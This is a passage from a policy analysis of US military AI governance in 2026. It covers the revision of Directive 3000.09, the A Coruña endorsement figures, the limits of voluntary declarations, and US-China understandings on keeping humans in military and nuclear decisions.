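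The directive bans neither kind. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, said at the time that it did not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (quoted in Breaking Defense (2023)). Instead it regulates how the department develops, tests and approves such weapons. On weapons it is stricter than the declaration, but it covers far less:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
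| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines, cyber tools or unarmed systems | all military AI |
| Human role | design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | no equivalent |
| Senior approval | specified officials approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding; the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent military need | senior officials, unspecified, oversee "high-consequence applications" |
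| Testing | realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts; new tests if the system changes | testing for defined uses |
| Failure | a weapon that cannot stay within its set time and area must stop or ask the operator | a suitable safeguard, with shutdown as an example |

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. American officials have long said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They hold that a commander can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to release a weapon, without controlling it afterwards. In June 2026, a defense official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This was misleading because the directive has an approval process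 specifically for weapons that can attack without a human in the loop.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

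Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what the new version might contain. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The memorandum does tell agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also includes much of the Political Declaration. Agencies must test AI systems, train staff in their limitations and hold commanders accountable. They must also be able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the declaration's measure on failures in the field. The memorandum has nothing comparable on auditable records, and the only bias it mentions is "ideological bias".

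Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, fears that a rushed revision will weaken the safeguards. Horowitz is less worried and told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would prefer that Congress write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

Even an unchanged directive would leave out much of the AI that American forces now use. It would not apply to the hypothetical target-recognition tool described earlier, because that tool only recommends targets. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should extend to software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the important decisions are moving to that software. The Biden administration had covered other military AI in a separate national security memorandum with guidance. Trump's memorandum rescinded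 both and gave officials 90 days to write a replacement. It is unclear whether they have finished it, so it is now harder to tell which rules apply to targeting software than which apply to autonomous weapons.

Signs of change are clearer in what the department is buying and building. Bondar and Mande report that its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a new command for drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, officials were setting deadlines for its creation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of this breaks the declaration, which does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may have.

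The department has also pressed AI companies to drop their own restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in early 2026 the department took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This shows that the department wanted to be free to use the models in these ways, but not that it has done so.

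In a more troubling case, American forces in the Iran war mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The forces were using AI to help identify targets in that war, but old data can cause such a mistake with or without AI, and under any administration. The strike is a good reason to carry out the declaration's measures, but it is weak evidence that the US has abandoned them.

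So far, American diplomacy has changed more clearly than the written rules for weapons. The text of the new directive would help show how far those rules have changed, especially whether they keep the two rounds of senior approval and the tests in realistic conditions. How often the department grants waivers matters as much. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But Congress now requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a newer requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

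### Whether American support brings in other states

The third REAIM document attracted fewer endorsements than the first two:

| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to Action, 2023 | 57 on the official list (about 60 in news reports) | yes | yes |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | yes | no |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending on the day; 40 by 26 February; 45 by early July | no | no |

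The last figure comes from the host's list, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). At least 16 governments that endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, must be missing from the list, and at least 12 that endorsed the Call to Action, including China, must be missing too. Liberia, Libya and Malawi had joined the American declaration but are not on the list either.

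The fall may have had causes other than Washington's absence. The A Coruña text was more concrete than its predecessors, and Afina told Waldersee that this made some governments uncomfortable. The summit had also slipped from the second half of 2025 to February 2026, and RSIS thinks that governments lost momentum in the meantime. When it met, Europeans were worried that the US might annex Greenland. A government that stayed away from joint agreements because of that strain was reacting to American policy, but not necessarily following the American example on military AI.

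Comparing the 35 signatures on the day of the summit with the final totals for the earlier texts would exaggerate the decline, because ten more governments joined in the next five months. Those ten made up more than a fifth of the July total, and others may have joined since.

Of NATO's 31 other members, 24 are on the Spanish list, though American allies are the governments one would most expect to follow Washington's lead. The missing seven are Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American protection against Russia, so they may have been reluctant to sign something that Washington had declined. But Finland, Norway and Romania have similar worries about Russia and still endorsed the text. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, which are American allies in the Pacific, also endorsed it, as did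 Pakistan, which had not joined the American declaration by early 2024.

The number of endorsers does not always fall when a major power is absent. China dropped out between the Hague and Seoul summits, yet the number rose slightly. No other NATO member voted with the US in the First Committee in 2025, though voting for three days of talks commits a government to less than endorsing the Pathways to Action does.

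American support may matter most when US diplomats ask other governments to join. The US declaration gained endorsers quickly while the State Department was recruiting for it. Some of those governments would probably have accepted similar principles from another sponsor, though perhaps more slowly.

If the US stays out again at the Nairobi summit in April 2027 but the number of endorsements returns to about 60, the US absence probably did little to cause the fall in 2026. Another low total would be harder to interpret unless some of the governments that did not endorse explained their decisions.

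### Whether voluntary texts change what armed forces do

Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* asks whether such agreements have any practical effect when the most powerful states openly sideline them. There is little evidence either way. Convincing evidence of an effect would be an army that tightened its testing or gave up a system because its government had endorsed one of these texts.

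A national policy that appeared after a summit would not by itself show that the summit led to it. NATO had adopted common principles in 2021, so many of the European endorsers would have been working on the subject anyway. The reports that some states gave at the Maryland plenary are also weak evidence, because those governments were describing their own conduct.

The "prisoner's dilemma" that Brekelmans described at A Coruña is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In the standard version, two rivals each choose whether to accept a limit. Each does better by rejecting it, whatever the other chooses, so both reject it, even though both would prefer that they had both accepted. A voluntary promise does not change this, because breaking it carries no penalty.

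Bondar and Mande make an American version of the argument. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write, because Russia is using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But they also write that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can plan its route, find a target and attack it without a link to an operator. They think Russia has come closest, but its lead may be smaller than their warning implies. They still support testing, and want American forces to experiment now, in their own exercises, and to evaluate how the systems fail as they become more autonomous.

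Brekelmans replied that the race makes work on responsible use more urgent. That is a reason to want an agreement, but it does not explain why a rival would comply with one.

Gallego (2026) offers a better reply, though the letter was about the American directive, not the summits. Gallego told Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to allied troops or civilians. The US could lose its bases or overflight rights in the country concerned after such an incident, and an enemy might deliberately trigger one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily. If this is right, an army that skips testing hurts itself even when its rival does the same, so the dilemma does not apply to testing.

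Some limits do fit the dilemma, such as a rule requiring human approval for each strike. Most drones today depend on a link to their operators, which an enemy can jam. An army that follows the rule loses the use of those drones when the link fails, while an army without it can keep attacking. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain such a limit by retaliating against violations, but only if they can detect the violations. Pearson notes that AI development is far more opaque than nuclear weapons development. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether a drone's software waits for permission to fire.

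Gallego's argument also makes it harder for supporters of the voluntary texts to explain why an army would need a declaration, if careful testing is already in its own interest. A declaration might still help armies that lack the expertise, or whose officials are in a hurry and need an argument for slowing down. If so, an effect would be easiest to find in endorsing states that had no policy on military AI before 2023. Researchers could compare these states' testing and training rules with those of similar states that did not endorse. Studying the United States would reveal very little, because it had its own rules years earlier.

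### Whether Washington and Beijing can settle it between themselves

The United States and China have twice reached an understanding on military AI, both times at a leaders' meeting during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, reached after China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months. It adds that China had until then resisted a "public declaration" on the subject, which implies that Beijing was now willing to support the principle openly. The understanding seems to have been a shared statement of principle, with no means of verification.

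The second understanding is broader and much less clear. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the result on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that "SI" ("super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI) makes. But he also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

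If humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes, the two armies could hardly use autonomous weapons at all. If the rule covers only the start of a major operation, a president could order a campaign and let software choose the individual targets. The second reading is more plausible because it fits both Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's plans for drones. Even then, a human could be "involved" in the decision without making it.

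The Reuters report mentions no written text and no Chinese confirmation, so Bessent's account is the source for what the understanding contains. The Lima understanding covers less, but it is easier to interpret because it reserves one kind of decision for humans. It does not cover software that supplies the information behind that decision, though the nuclear clause in the Blueprint arguably did.

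The American side of the Lima understanding has also become less certain in public documents. In October 2024 a Biden memorandum prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced it, and the public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The policy may not have changed, because the new memorandum also provides for a classified annex. Congress could remove some of the doubt. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the armed forces from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

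Talks between the two governments have one clear advantage over the summits because they include the two countries that declined the Pathways to Action. They also avoid the administration's objection to the UN. If Bessent's account is accurate, the administration is more willing to accept norms than its conduct at A Coruña suggested, provided the leaders agree on them directly.

But neither understanding appears to cover the main subjects of the Political Declaration and the Pathways to Action, such as testing, training and legal review. Bessent referred to "other safeguards" without saying what they were. Russia, Israel and other countries that use AI in war are not party to either understanding. An understanding of this kind could reduce the risk of a disastrous decision in a crisis between the two governments, but it would do little about a badly tested targeting tool in a third country.

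A Chinese statement in similar terms would show that Beijing accepts the Shenzhen understanding, and a published text could define a "major" operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which would be an obvious occasion to release both.
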